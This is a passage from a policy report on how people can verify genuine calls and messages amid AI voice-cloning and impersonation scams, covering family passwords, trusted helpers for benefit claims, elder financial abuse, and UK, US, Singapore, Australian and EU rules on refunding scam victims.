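A daughter ringing from a borrowed phone cannot put a notice in an app as a bank can, but relatives can agree on a word that a caller must give in an emergency. CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) found that 74% of Australians agreed they should set up such a word and 20% had done so.

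*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that a man rang Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, and said a drug cartel had her daughter. He played a recording of what sounded like the daughter crying. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She then rang her daughter, who had been at work all day.

A password might have saved Del Mastro, but the caller had prepared for questions. The recorded voice cut off after a few sentences, and he told her not to speak. He could also have said that her daughter was too frightened to remember the word. Del Mastro eventually learned the truth by ringing her daughter's own number, which needed no planning but was hard to do while a man shouted at her to keep going.

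The password can also cause harm by leading people to refuse genuine calls. A real daughter who has just been in a car crash may forget it, and a grandmother with dementia may forget that there is one. When the password is missing, ringing back on the usual number or ringing another relative would be safer than assuming the call is fake.

An account name is weaker proof of who sent a message than people expect. Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers used a hijacked WhatsApp account to message the owner's contacts, usually asking for a loan or help with a bank transfer. The messages appeared in the victim's usual conversation with the account's owner. Most victims discovered the scam only when they checked with their friend.

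### What each check requires

| Check | Who does the work | What the recipient needs | How it fails | Can criminals copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | Recipient, then bank staff | Phone on a connected network, minutes or credit, hearing, time on hold | Scammer keeps her on the line; covers banks only | No, if she dials it herself |
| gov.sg texts | Agencies and phone companies | Any mobile, ability to read the text, knowledge of the name | Does not cover calls or WhatsApp | Not by ordinary text; other messaging services have been a loophole |
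| 1799 helpline | Recipient, then helpline staff | Phone, ability to explain what happened | She has no doubts and never rings | No, if she dials it herself |
| Police number 6000 0999 | Police and phone companies | A display she can read, memory of the number | Other agencies still use ordinary numbers | Only by getting past the networks' blocks on faked numbers |
| Nigerian code | Sender quotes it, recipient compares it | Literacy, memory or the old text | People reply without it, or forget it | Yes, after seeing one message |
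| Call status in a bank app | Bank's system, then recipient | Smartphone, data, ability to use the app during a call | No help without the app | Not the screen itself, but a criminal may trick her into approving a real prompt |
| Family password | Both relatives | An agreement in advance, memory under stress | Panic or forgetting | Yes, once someone learns it |

A deaf person may find the texts and apps easiest, while many blind people in the Social Security study relied on the phone. Someone with poor English may recognise a familiar sender name but struggle to explain a complicated story to a helpline. An agency that offered only one of these checks would exclude some people.

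### When a check is worth the trouble

Under the earlier decision rule, a perfect check is worth making only if it costs less than the expected benefit of a contact. Suppose two households each get fifty contacts, one of which is genuine and worth $300. They cannot tell which one is genuine, so each has to ring a checking line for all fifty. Both value their time at $15 an hour.

The first household has unlimited calls and waits ten minutes for an answer. Each check costs $2.50 in time, so fifty checks cost $125, which is $175 less than the household would lose by ignoring every contact. The second household uses a prepaid phone and waits half an hour. Each check costs $7.50 in time and, say, $5 in credit, so fifty cost $625. This household is better off ignoring every contact and losing the $300.

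The break-even cost is $6 a check. A half-minute glance at an app costs about 12 cents, so the second household would gain too if it had a smartphone. In practice, people dismiss the obvious fakes before checking the rest, which lowers the cost for both households.

The number of fakes matters as much as the length of the queue. If one contact in five were genuine, as in the first example, the second household would spend $62.50 to find its $300, so checking would be worthwhile. If criminals sent so many fakes that only one contact in 150 was genuine, the first household would spend $375 and would also do better to give up. AI that makes fakes cheaper can therefore make a good check not worth using, even if nobody falls for the fakes.

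### Who should do the work

Herley's objection, that security advice demands effort from everyone to protect a few, also applies to most caller checks. The same check often takes more effort for vulnerable people, as it does for the second household. In the Australian survey, only about a quarter as many people had set a family password as thought they should, which suggests that people notice the effort or at least put the task off.

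Senders can do the authenticating instead of recipients. Checking a protected sender name takes the recipient the same few seconds however long the bank's queue is, and she can ignore the fakes without ringing anyone. The best evidence for this approach is the absence of scam texts under the gov.sg name. The spam-list trial in the American vaccination surveys also supports it, because the people called had nothing extra to do.

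The sender supplied both the Nigerian code and the CDC's displayed name, and neither made much difference to how many people replied or picked up. Singapore's protected texts didn't stop criminals from phoning people or messaging them on WhatsApp.

I think the difference between gov.sg and the Nigerian code comes mainly from who enforces them. Singapore's phone companies can refuse to carry a text from someone who has no right to use the name. Nobody did this for the Nigerian code, so each participant had to remember it, compare it and refuse any message without it. A sender can spare people most of this checking only if someone else on the network stops impostors from using its name.

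Even then, the recipient has to learn the name and know which kinds of contact it covers. A 159-style line is still useful for calls that carry no protected mark, and it would be fairer if the call were free and staff answered quickly. Nationwide's freephone line offers at least part of this.

Singapore could soon provide the missing evidence on genuine calls. If its agencies adopt the common prefix in stages, the government could compare how often people answer each agency's calls before and after it switches, and whether they then keep the appointment or send in the form.

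## Trusted helpers: benefit advisers, clinic navigators and relatives

A trusted helper is a person or organisation the recipient already trusts, who passes on genuine outreach or vouches for it. Researchers usually use the term "trusted intermediary". Helpers include paid benefit advisers and relatives such as grandsons. A pensioner who can't use a bank app or wait on hold for half an hour to check that contact is genuine may still believe someone she knows. Unlike a caller check, a helper can also fill in forms for her, but the access this requires may let the helper steal from her.

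### Food benefits in Pennsylvania

The strongest evidence on human help comes from a trial in Pennsylvania, described in Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). It covered 31,888 people aged 60 and over who had Medicaid and probably qualified for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but did not get it. In 2016, a randomly chosen third were not contacted. Another third got a letter from the head of the state's Department of Human Services with the department's phone number, and most of those who didn't ring got a reminder postcard eight weeks later.

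The last third got almost the same letter and postcard, but with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a Philadelphia non-profit. Its staff worked out what each caller might receive, filled in the application and helped with the documents. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Gain over no letter | Cost per extra person enrolled |
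|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 6% | | |
| Letter | 11% | 5 points | About $20 |
| Letter and phone help | 18% | 12 points | About $60 |

Adding phone help to the letter more than doubled its effect, but each person added by the help cost more than the $60 average. For every 10,000 people, letters alone would enrol 500 more for about $10,000, while letters with help would enrol 1,200 more for about $72,000. The help therefore cost about $89 for each of the 700 people it added. That still looks cheap, because SNAP is worth about $1,500 a year on average to older households that qualify, although the people who enrolled because of the trial received less than those who enrolled unprompted.

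The people who rang were also healthier than those who never did, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. Those who never rang therefore seemed to need more help.

The trial measured the value of help but provides little evidence about distrust. Help began only after someone had believed the letter enough to phone, so it did not reach people who threw the letter away as a scam. About 30% of people in each letter group phoned. The trial can't show how many of the other 70% threw the letter away for that reason, since some will not have opened the envelope and others may not have wanted SNAP.

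There are two hints that appearance mattered less than one might expect. Both letters came from the same official, but one gave the number of the "PA Benefits Center", the local name for Benefits Data Trust, and that number drew about as many calls as the department's own. A quarter of the people in each letter group got a version that borrowed its wording and graphics from credit card offers, apparently with little or no effect. That is surprising, because a man in Idaho threw away his relief card after mistaking it for a credit card offer.

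### Does it matter who sends the message?

To find out whether a trusted name prevents refusals, researchers have to send the same offer under different names. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments, with a million observations, on a US tax credit for low-income workers that about a fifth of eligible households don't claim. Across the experiments, the researchers varied the messenger, content, design and channel of the messages, and found no evidence that any of this made people more likely to file a tax return or claim the credit. This doesn't settle whether a trusted name prevents refusals, because people have to file a return to get the credit, and a trusted name on the letter doesn't make filing easier.

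A British trial would be a better test. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, researchers planned to write to low-income pensioners who were entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up to the state pension, but weren't claiming it. Some letters would carry the local council's branding and others that of Age UK, a charity the researchers describe as highly trusted. An update to the entry moved the end date to April 2025, but the results don't appear to have been published.

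In October 2025 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began its own trial, announced in *Fresh drive to boost Pension Credit take-up*. The trial involves a letter to 2,000 pensioners, in partnership with the charities Age UK and Independent Age. The announcement mentions no version of the letter without the charities, so the trial may not show what difference they make.

Official letters can prompt claims without a charity's name on them. DWP wrote to 2,409 households in ten areas in July 2023 and sent a reminder in September (Yates, Gifford and colleagues, 2024, *Pension Credit 'Invitation to Claim' Trial*). Within about four months, 11.1% had made a successful claim, compared with 2.3% of similar households elsewhere. Among the 708 households that probably qualified, 27.5% made a successful claim, compared with 4.6% elsewhere. Their average award was nearly £51 a week. DWP did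 not choose the areas at random, but that cannot explain all of such a large gap. Nearly two-thirds of the 708 still made no claim, and nobody knows how many of them doubted the letter.

Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up*, ran four field experiments with 542,804 people to test more proactive government outreach and different wording. Replying in *Leveraging health care settings to strengthen trust in light-touch benefit outreach*, Guido, Maier and Martin (2026) accept that low-cost messages from an agency did nearly as well as more intensive outreach, but they argue that researchers have neglected trust in the messenger and recommend clinics as senders. In one city, clinics texted nearly 70,000 patients and more than 1,400 (about 2%) enrolled in the Lifeline phone programme, but no other sender made the same offer for comparison. Guido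 and colleagues are affiliated with Link Health, a programme that enrols patients in benefits at clinics.

*Linkage of Emergency Department Patients With Public Benefits Navigators via Text Messages* (Kilaru, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Philadelphia. The researchers met 160 emergency patients in person, checked which benefits they were missing and gave everyone a flyer with a dedicated phone number at Benefits Data Trust. A random half also got four texts over the next two weeks. In that time, 20 of the 79 people who got texts called the number, and none of the 81 who got only the flyer did.

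Within 30 days, 14 of the 79 patients (18%) had applied for something. Guido and colleagues describe these patients as having enrolled, but Kilaru and colleagues could not see whether the applications succeeded. The result is also better evidence about reminders than about trust, because a member of the research team had explained the offer to both groups face to face. An introduction from a credible person was not enough when nobody followed it up. We still don't know whether the texts would have worked without the introduction, and the answer would be better evidence on refusal harm.

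### Navigators in Boston clinics

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, introduced patients to its online portal through its clinics. *A system-wide approach to digital equity* (Rodriguez, Zelen and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of 12 navigators who together spoke the six most common languages among the group's patients after English. They helped patients join the portal and showed them how to use it. From May 2021 to November 2022 they tried to contact 16,045 patients, in person or by phone, and reached 13,413 (84%). Of those reached, 8,193 (61%) joined the portal.

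Only about 9% of patients replied to the Rochester texts. The Boston figure combines two methods, though, and phone calls worked badly by themselves. When navigators called without warning, patients were busy or hard to guide through the steps. Calls went better when the clinic had supplied a list of patients or posted a letter first. In clinics with few portal users, a navigator worked on site, so patients had little reason to suspect a scam. Enrolment in one of those clinics rose from 42% to 74%, but there was no control group, so some of that rise could have happened anyway.

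Teams that worked by phone reached far fewer people. In *Remote enrollment into a telehealth-delivering patient portal*, student volunteers could not contact 51% of eligible patients, and 71% of those they contacted did not enrol. The students in *Bridging the Telehealth Digital Divide With Collegiate Navigators* reached 229 of 1,185 patients, or 19%. In *Feasibility and Effectiveness of an Urgent Care–Community Partnership to Reduce Disparities*, trainers reached fewer than half of the patients that doctors had referred to them. Distrust is only one possible reason, since 15% of eligible patients in the first project had no working phone number on file.

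Rodriguez and colleagues report the programme's staffing but not its cost. It had the equivalent of 14.4 full-time posts, including managers. If all were filled for the whole 19 months, each post produced about 360 enrolments a year. Assuming each post cost $80,000 a year, the hospital group paid roughly $220 per enrolment from its health equity budget. The navigators also did other work, and patients who can log in have a way to check strange texts that appear to come from their clinic.

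### How educators earn trust in Ireland

Teachers of digital skills have to win learners over before they can help them. Gruben, Sheil and colleagues (2025), in *It's Like Not Being Able to Read and Write*, interviewed 34 people who teach older adults in Ireland to use phones and computers. Fear came up as a barrier in 25 of the interviews and scams in 26. Some learners worried about criminals, and others feared that pressing one wrong button would wipe their phone book.

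The educators mostly built trust by letting learners decide what to learn. Eighteen asked on the first day what people wanted, and one used sports results to teach web browsing. They went slowly, repeated steps and left time for chat. Chatting also showed learners that others were struggling. This trust takes weeks to build, but many charities expect volunteers to end contact when a course finishes, to protect both sides, even though some learners are lonely and have just found someone to ask for help.

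The educators also set limits that relatives rarely set. Several would not teach online banking on a real account, because they did not want to see a learner's details or show their own, so they asked banks for dummy versions to practise on. Someone who learns on a dummy site can later check an alert herself without having given anyone her password.

The educators were less sure of their own knowledge. Twelve wanted more training, particularly in security, and one said of her team, "We're kind of guessing half the time." Educators have more authority than a leaflet, so one who mistakes a genuine message for a scam can do more to make a learner refuse it. Gruben and colleagues interviewed no learners, so they can't show whether the courses changed how people respond to real or fake messages.

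### Relatives

Most help comes from family. DWP's *Pension Credit Journeys* (2026) draws on interviews with 70 pensioners and people who had helped them. The helpers were mostly children, spouses and siblings. They tended to complete the whole claim, often because the pensioner was ill, spoke little English or did not use the internet. Without their help, some claims might never have been made.

In the same project, relatives got in the way of a genuine caller. Some people invited for interview, or their families, suspected the invitation was a scam, and call-screening devices that could not take voicemail blocked reminder calls. The researchers concluded that a DWP number people could ring to confirm the project might have improved trust significantly. Without a number to ring, a suspicious daughter cannot quickly check that the contact is genuine, so the safe course is to tell her father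 to refuse.

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) heard about this kind of refusal in six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States (*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*). Participants knew that scammers could imitate a grandchild's voice, and many said AI made them worry more about what was real. They relied on younger relatives to cope. Some had agreed code words, and others would ring a family member to check a story. One woman asked a caller who claimed to be her grandson which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up.

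Relatives had also told many of them not to deal with unknown callers at all. One participant followed her grandson's rule that anyone with something important to say would leave a message. Participants said that ignoring all unknown callers had made them miss important information, including urgent medical notifications. This is among the clearest accounts of harm from refusing contact in people who also fear AI scams. But LaRubbio and colleagues don't say how many people missed something, and the grandson would have given the same advice about ordinary robocalls.

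LaRubbio and colleagues propose teaching young people, in school and through social media, to talk to older relatives about code words and checking. Grandchildren have a reason to take part, because criminals may use their voices. The lessons would be better if they also covered genuine calls, because a teenager who learns only about deepfakes will probably pass on the rule about never answering.

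Eleven of the Irish educators said that families do tasks for learners instead of teaching them how, and some learners had stopped asking because their children got cross. Doing the task for someone solves the immediate problem but leaves them just as dependent on help. Victims in the middle of an investment scam also sometimes reject their families' correct warnings.

### Trusted contacts at brokerage firms

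US stockbrokers have a more formal way to bring in a relative or friend. Since February 2018, their regulator, FINRA, has required firms to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a "trusted contact" from each individual customer. The customer can decline and still open an account. The firm may call the contact if it suspects financial exploitation, or to confirm the customer's whereabouts or health. The contact can't trade, withdraw money or make decisions on the account.

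This is a good model because it separates vouching for someone from handling her money. It also gives a genuine caller another way to reach the customer. If she hangs up on her broker's fraud team, the team can try her son, who may be able to persuade her to ring the firm on its usual number, though he may also think the call is a scam. A benefits office could do the same by asking each claimant for a contact and trying that person before closing a file.

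A separate FINRA rule lets firms put a temporary hold on suspicious withdrawals by customers aged 65 and over. Firms must notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless they reasonably believe the contact is involved in exploiting the customer.

### When the helper is the thief

Elder financial abuse here means the theft or misuse of an older person's money or property by someone they have reason to trust, such as a relative, carer or friend. In stranger fraud, the criminal has to win that trust first. Some agencies use one term for both, which obscures the difference that matters when choosing a helper.

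Financial abuse of older people by relatives seems to be about as common as fraud by strangers. Acierno, Hernandez and colleagues (2010) interviewed 5,777 Americans aged 60 and over by phone for the National Elder Mistreatment Study, and 5.2% reported current financial abuse by a family member. Gruben and colleagues quote an estimate that about 5.4% of older Americans without cognitive impairment fall victim to financial fraud each year.

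Other surveys give lower figures. In *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014) surveyed 4,156 people aged 60 and over in New York State and found that 2.7% had been financially exploited in the past year. Relatives made up about 58% of the perpetrators, friends and neighbours 17%, and paid home care aides 15%. People in poverty and those who needed help with everyday tasks were at higher risk, and they are also the most likely to need a helper with their benefits. The survey left out people with cognitive impairment, so it probably misses many of the worst cases.

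The losses can be larger too. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, analysed the reports that banks and other firms file when they suspect abuse of an older customer. The average loss was about $50,000 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. These are cases that a firm noticed, which will tend to be the larger ones, so small thefts, such as a relative taking $40 a week from a purse, won't appear.

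This evidence doesn't show that a typical daughter is a risk, since more than 97% of people in the New York survey reported no exploitation in the past year. But "ask someone you trust" is incomplete advice, because the risk depends on what the helper can access. A relative who only rings the clinic to ask whether a call was real needs no access to money. One who completes a benefit claim sees identity numbers and income, and one who runs the online banking can take all the money in the accounts. Gruben and colleagues cite research showing that close associates often know an older person's banking login.

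A relative who steals also has a reason to keep genuine callers away. If he tells his aunt that the bank's fraud team are scammers, she will refuse their help on the advice of the person she trusts most. No study cited here measures how often this happens. A second helper who doesn't depend on the first would make this deception harder.

Scammers can also pose as helpers. Recovery scammers already offer to retrieve stolen money, and benefits advice would be easy to imitate. The Pennsylvania advisers asked callers about their income, expenses and household, details an identity thief would also want. A letter with Age UK's logo would raise the same doubt as the Treasury's seal on the relief cards. Using a helper's name reduces refusals safely only if the recipient knew the helper beforehand or can confirm the contact through a number she already has.

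### People without a helper

Gruben and colleagues report from their earlier research that a quarter of older adults feel they have no family support with online safety. Emigration has left some older people in Ireland without close relatives nearby, and scams can drive families apart. Courses don't reach everyone either, because some rural learners have no bus to the class and only one of 11 teaching centres offered remote help.

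Home visits are one way to reach people who refuse genuine contact. In *Does domiciliary welfare rights advice improve health-related quality of life*, a trial in England, advisers visited people aged 60 and over to look for benefits they were missing. Of the 381 people offered a visit, 23 (6%) declined it and 84 (22%) were awarded an extra benefit. Everyone had already agreed to take part in the study, so the refusal rate would be higher for unannounced visits. People also waited a median of 58 days for their first visit.

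### Who pays the helper

| Helper | Who pays | What the helper can see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits Data Trust | Government contracts and foundations | Income, expenses and documents needed for a claim |
| Boston navigators | The hospital group | Portal enrolment and use |
| Irish educators | Mostly government; 10 of the 34 were volunteers | Whatever the learner brings, but several refuse bank details |
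| Relatives | Nobody | Anything from one phone call to full control of the money |
| Trusted contact | Nobody; the firm pays for the calls | Information the firm chooses to share |

Relatives' help looks free to agencies because nobody records their time. A survey from the late 1990s, cited by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, found that a SNAP application took about five hours, including two trips. At $15 an hour, five hours of a daughter's time is worth $75, though the rules have since become easier. If she has to take unpaid leave, a poor family loses those wages to get help that a better-off family may not need.

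Paid helpers reach people without relatives, but most depend on budgets that can be cut. *Higher and Lower Intensity Outreach to Increase Enrollment* reports a trial with 85 people in each group, in which phone calls and a letter enrolled more people in a Medicaid food programme than letters alone but took more staff time. One Irish educator said there was enough demand to run ten times as many courses. The agency that sends the outreach has the best reason to fund advisers, because they finish the work its letters start. It should not be the only funder, because advisers must be free to tell people when the agency is wrong.

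In its last full year, Benefits Data Trust submitted nearly 48,000 applications for 27,018 households served by Pennsylvania's Department of Aging, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the loss of Benefits Data Trust means for two government agencies* (2024). It then ran short of cash and closed on 24 August 2024, saying it had found no sustainable way to continue (Benefits Data Trust, 2024). It laid off all 273 employees and shut its call centre, as WHYY's *Philly's Benefits Data Trust shutters after 20 years* reports. Former clients who trusted that number could no longer call it to check whether an offer of help was real.

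## The UK reimbursement rule and other laws on who pays

No law required anyone to keep Benefits Data Trust open, so its former clients have to do without it. Several countries have laws on who bears the loss when a victim sends money to a scammer, and the UK's helps the widest range of victims. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer to a scammer. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer authorises the payment.

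### What the UK rule covers

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains that the rule covers transfers that individuals, very small businesses and charities make from one UK account to another. The transfer must go through Faster Payments, which carries most such payments, or CHAPS, which people use for large sums such as house purchases. Victims have the same rights whatever methods the criminal used, including a cloned voice.

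The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad or disputes with genuine sellers. Someone who buys cryptocurrency through an exchange and then sends it to a scammer gets no refund either, nor does someone who hands cash to a courier. Karen, who dismissed the FBI's email about her fake cryptocurrency investment, would probably have had no claim if she had lived in Britain.

The customer's bank decides the claim. It normally has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information. It must refund up to £85,000 per claim, but can deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half the cost from the firm that received the money. The regulator wanted receiving firms to pay because they provide the accounts that criminals use.

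A bank can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Customers have to take account of any warning from their bank or a national authority that a particular payment is probably a scam. They also have to report the scam promptly and no later than 13 months after the last payment, answer reasonable questions, and agree to involve the police. To refuse a refund because a customer failed in one of these duties, the bank must also prove a "significant degree of carelessness".

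If a customer is vulnerable, a bank cannot apply the excess or refuse a claim for carelessness, though the £85,000 cap still applies. A vulnerable customer is someone whose circumstances make her especially susceptible to harm. Old age or disability does not qualify her automatically, because the bank has to judge how far her circumstances led to the fraud.

### One claim worked through

Suppose a caller posing as a bank's fraud team persuades a woman to move £8,800 to a "safe account" at another bank. Stop Scams UK gives that figure as the average loss to bank impersonation.

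| | Ordinary customer | Ordinary customer whose bank waives the excess | Vulnerable customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets back | £8,700 | £8,800 | £8,800 |
| Her own bank pays | £4,350 | £4,450 | £4,400 |
| The receiving bank pays | £4,350 | £4,350 | £4,400 |
| She gets back if her bank proves gross negligence | Nothing | Nothing | £8,800 |

The receiving bank pays £50 less when the customer's bank chooses to waive the excess. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications*, it can't make that deduction when the customer is vulnerable, because her bank must waive the excess.

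For this woman, being classed as vulnerable matters mostly because her bank can't refuse to reimburse her for carelessness. The excess matters more for small losses, since it takes two-thirds of a £150 loss, which may have been a poor household's food money.

Banks apply these tests very differently. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, reports that the share of claims in which firms classed customers as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others rejected none. The same woman could therefore get everything back from one bank and nothing from another. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but she would have to argue her case again.

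### What has changed since 2024

In the rule's first 18 months, to 31 March 2026, firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims the rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Firms settled 82% of claims within five business days.

The share reimbursed is lower when scams outside the rule are included. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, also counts transfers abroad and losses by larger companies. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that, by UK Finance's figures, victims lost £316 million (the same number by coincidence) in the first half of 2026 and got 65% of it back.

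Frontier compared the rule's first year with the period before it, mainly 2023.

| | Before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Lost to scams per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Lost to scams through transfers abroad, per year | £21 million | £60 million |
| Sent to crypto exchanges in scams, per year | £59 million | £153 million |

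Losses on Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The last two rows show losses growing where the rule does not apply. Most people Frontier interviewed thought criminals had moved at least some of their business there, although cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the rule.

By contrast, UK Finance's figures show losses to APP fraud rising 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, Reuters reported (Seers, 2026). Much of the disagreement arises because Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the date when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of the 2025 claims were for payments made before the rule. UK Finance (2026) makes the fair objection that Frontier's method misses slow-moving scams, and Frontier says it can't yet judge the trend in investment fraud.

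Scams from before October 2024 are a less convincing explanation for the newest rise in cases, which was 25% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. About 69% of all cases were purchase scams, in which the buyer usually notices fairly soon that nothing has arrived, so most of the extra cases are unlikely to be that old. The fall that Frontier measured may therefore not have lasted.

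### Do refunds make people careless?

Before the rule, some banks warned that customers would be less careful if they expected a refund, and that some people would invent scams to claim one. The regulator also worried about carelessness, so it allowed the excess. It also cut the planned cap from £415,000 to £85,000 after parts of the industry objected, as Ramsey reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, an article for the consumer group Which?.

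There is little sign so far of customers being careless or making false claims. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for carelessness and 0.5% because they could show the customer was lying. Both figures are probably too low, since firms told Frontier that the carelessness test was hard to use, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove.

The evidence on carelessness is also weak because few people know about the rule. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of it, and about half of victims asked for their money back. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so the rule's effect on carelessness can be properly tested only if awareness grows.

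Which? argues that firms prevent fraud when they have to pay for it. The best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the biggest cut was 23%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to do better in the next one. But payment firms told Frontier that the rule had led them to improve their controls or to do so sooner, and most receiving firms had paid nothing before the rule.

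Banks reply that most scams start elsewhere. UK Finance (2026) traces 66% of cases in 2025 to online platforms and 17% to phone networks, and it wants enforceable duties on companies in both industries. If firms act against scams when they have to cover the losses, as Which? says, the same reasoning applies to a social media company that sells advertisements to fake investment brokers. Which? also wants platforms to do more, so it and the banks disagree mainly about whether banks should pay as well.

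The rule's measured net gain is small. Frontier compares the £73 million fall in fraud with £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for firms, such as fraud controls and claims handling. If it includes scams that are slow to be reported and attributes the whole rise in scams involving transfers abroad to the rule, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true figure is higher, partly because AI would probably have made fraud grow without the rule, but it could not measure this. It also did not put a monetary value on the distress that an estimated 29,600 people a year avoided.

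### Who pays in the US, Singapore, Australia and the EU

In the United States, whether a bank must refund a scam victim depends on who made the transfer. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a bank must refund most of an unauthorised transfer. A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days loses at most $50, even if she was careless. The rule also protects her if a scammer tricked her out of the code and made the transfer himself. If he persuades her to send the money herself, the transfer is authorised and the bank owes her nothing under this rule.

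Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It covers phishing, in which a victim enters her details on a fake website or app and a criminal uses them to take her money. Her bank pays if it failed one of its duties, such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties, her phone company pays if it failed to block fake sender names or texts with known malicious links. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover payments she made herself or details she gave away over the phone. Scammers who pose as officials in Singapore mainly use calls and WhatsApp, so the framework probably excludes most of their victims.

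Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. The government chose to regulate banks, phone companies and digital platforms first. These firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and penalties for a serious breach can exceed A$50 million. A victim can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties, but refunds are not automatic. The framework spreads responsibility more widely than the UK rule, but it leaves victims to argue about what a platform or phone company should have done.

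The European Union has agreed to a refund right for one kind of impersonation scam, in which a criminal poses as a bank or another payment firm. The customer's own provider must refund the full amount if she reports the scam to the provider and the police. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* adds that online platforms will be liable if they leave up fraudulent content after someone reports it.

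These European rules do not apply yet. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 27 November 2025 (DLA Piper, *PSD3 and PSR*, 2026), and a European Parliament committee approved the refund regulation by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so 2028 at the earliest. In Ireland, APP fraud's share of payment fraud by value rose from 35% in 2024 to more than 45%, according to a central bank review summarised in The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*.

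The woman who sent £8,800 to a fake bank caller would fare very differently in the five places.

| Law | Who bears her loss | When the answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The two banks, apart from up to £100 | She was grossly negligent, or sent the money abroad |
| US | She does | The caller made the transfer himself |
| Singapore | She does | She typed her details into a fake website, and her bank or phone company had failed a duty |
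| Australia | She does | A regulated firm broke its duties |
| EU, once the rules apply | Her bank | The caller posed as someone other than a payment firm |

### When the loss came from refusing genuine contact

None of these laws would help the woman who hung up on the benefits office, because they deal with money that reached a criminal and she sent none. She may be able to appeal against the office's decision or apply again, but she has to discover her mistake first. A patient who deletes a real text about an appointment is in the same position.

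Ignoring a fraud warning is different because it can lead to a payment. Suppose a British bank rings a customer to warn that her next transfer is going to a scammer, but she takes the call for a fake, hangs up and sends the money. The UK rule still entitles her to a refund unless her bank can prove gross negligence, which would be hard if scammers regularly make the same call. If she is vulnerable, she gets the refund even if she was grossly negligent. In such cases, the rule moves part of the cost of refusing genuine contact from the customer to the banks.

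It is still uncertain how much protection an ordinary customer has. A warning counts against her only if it is specific to her and clearly assesses how likely the payment is to be a scam. The test does not cover whether she could check that the warning was real. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 on whether firms need clearer guidance on customer caution, and a decision for May 2027. The regulator could use that guidance to require banks to offer customers a way to check a warning before the banks rely on it.

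The laws that make contact easier to verify apply mostly to phone companies. Australia has passed a law to set up a register of text sender names like Singapore's. Since 2021, US phone companies have had to attach digital signatures to calls on their modern networks, which helps show that a caller has the right to use a number. These laws don't require a clinic or benefits office to give people an easy way to confirm that a call is genuine.

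Refund rules may encourage such checks indirectly. A British bank pays half the loss when someone impersonates it to its own customer, so a screen in its app that exposes fake callers can save it money. A benefits office pays nothing when a criminal uses its name. This could be one reason so many of the caller checks described earlier came from banks, though Monzo launched its version before the UK rule took effect and CommBank built one without such a rule.

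The fraud figures can't show whether customers are also refusing more genuine calls. UK Finance (2025) reported that impersonation scams fell by 16% in number and 14% in value in the first half of 2025, and credited education campaigns with part of the fall. Customers may have become better at spotting fakes, or they may have stopped listening to anyone who claims to be from their bank.

### Delayed payments, repeated warnings and closed accounts

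A bank's fraud system can also raise false alarms, and the UK rule gives banks a reason to accept many of them. If it costs a bank £10 in staff time to stop a payment and question the customer, and missing an £8,800 scam costs it about £4,400, the bank breaks even when one in 440 stopped payments is a scam. If each stop also costs the customer £100, perhaps because her rent arrives late, then about one in 80 must be a scam for the stops to be worthwhile overall, counting the full £8,800 loss. The bank doesn't pay the customer's £100, so it has little reason to count it.

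Victims were worse off before the rule, when a bank that refunded nobody had no direct financial reason to stop these payments. The problem now is that banks pay for missed scams but usually not for false alarms.

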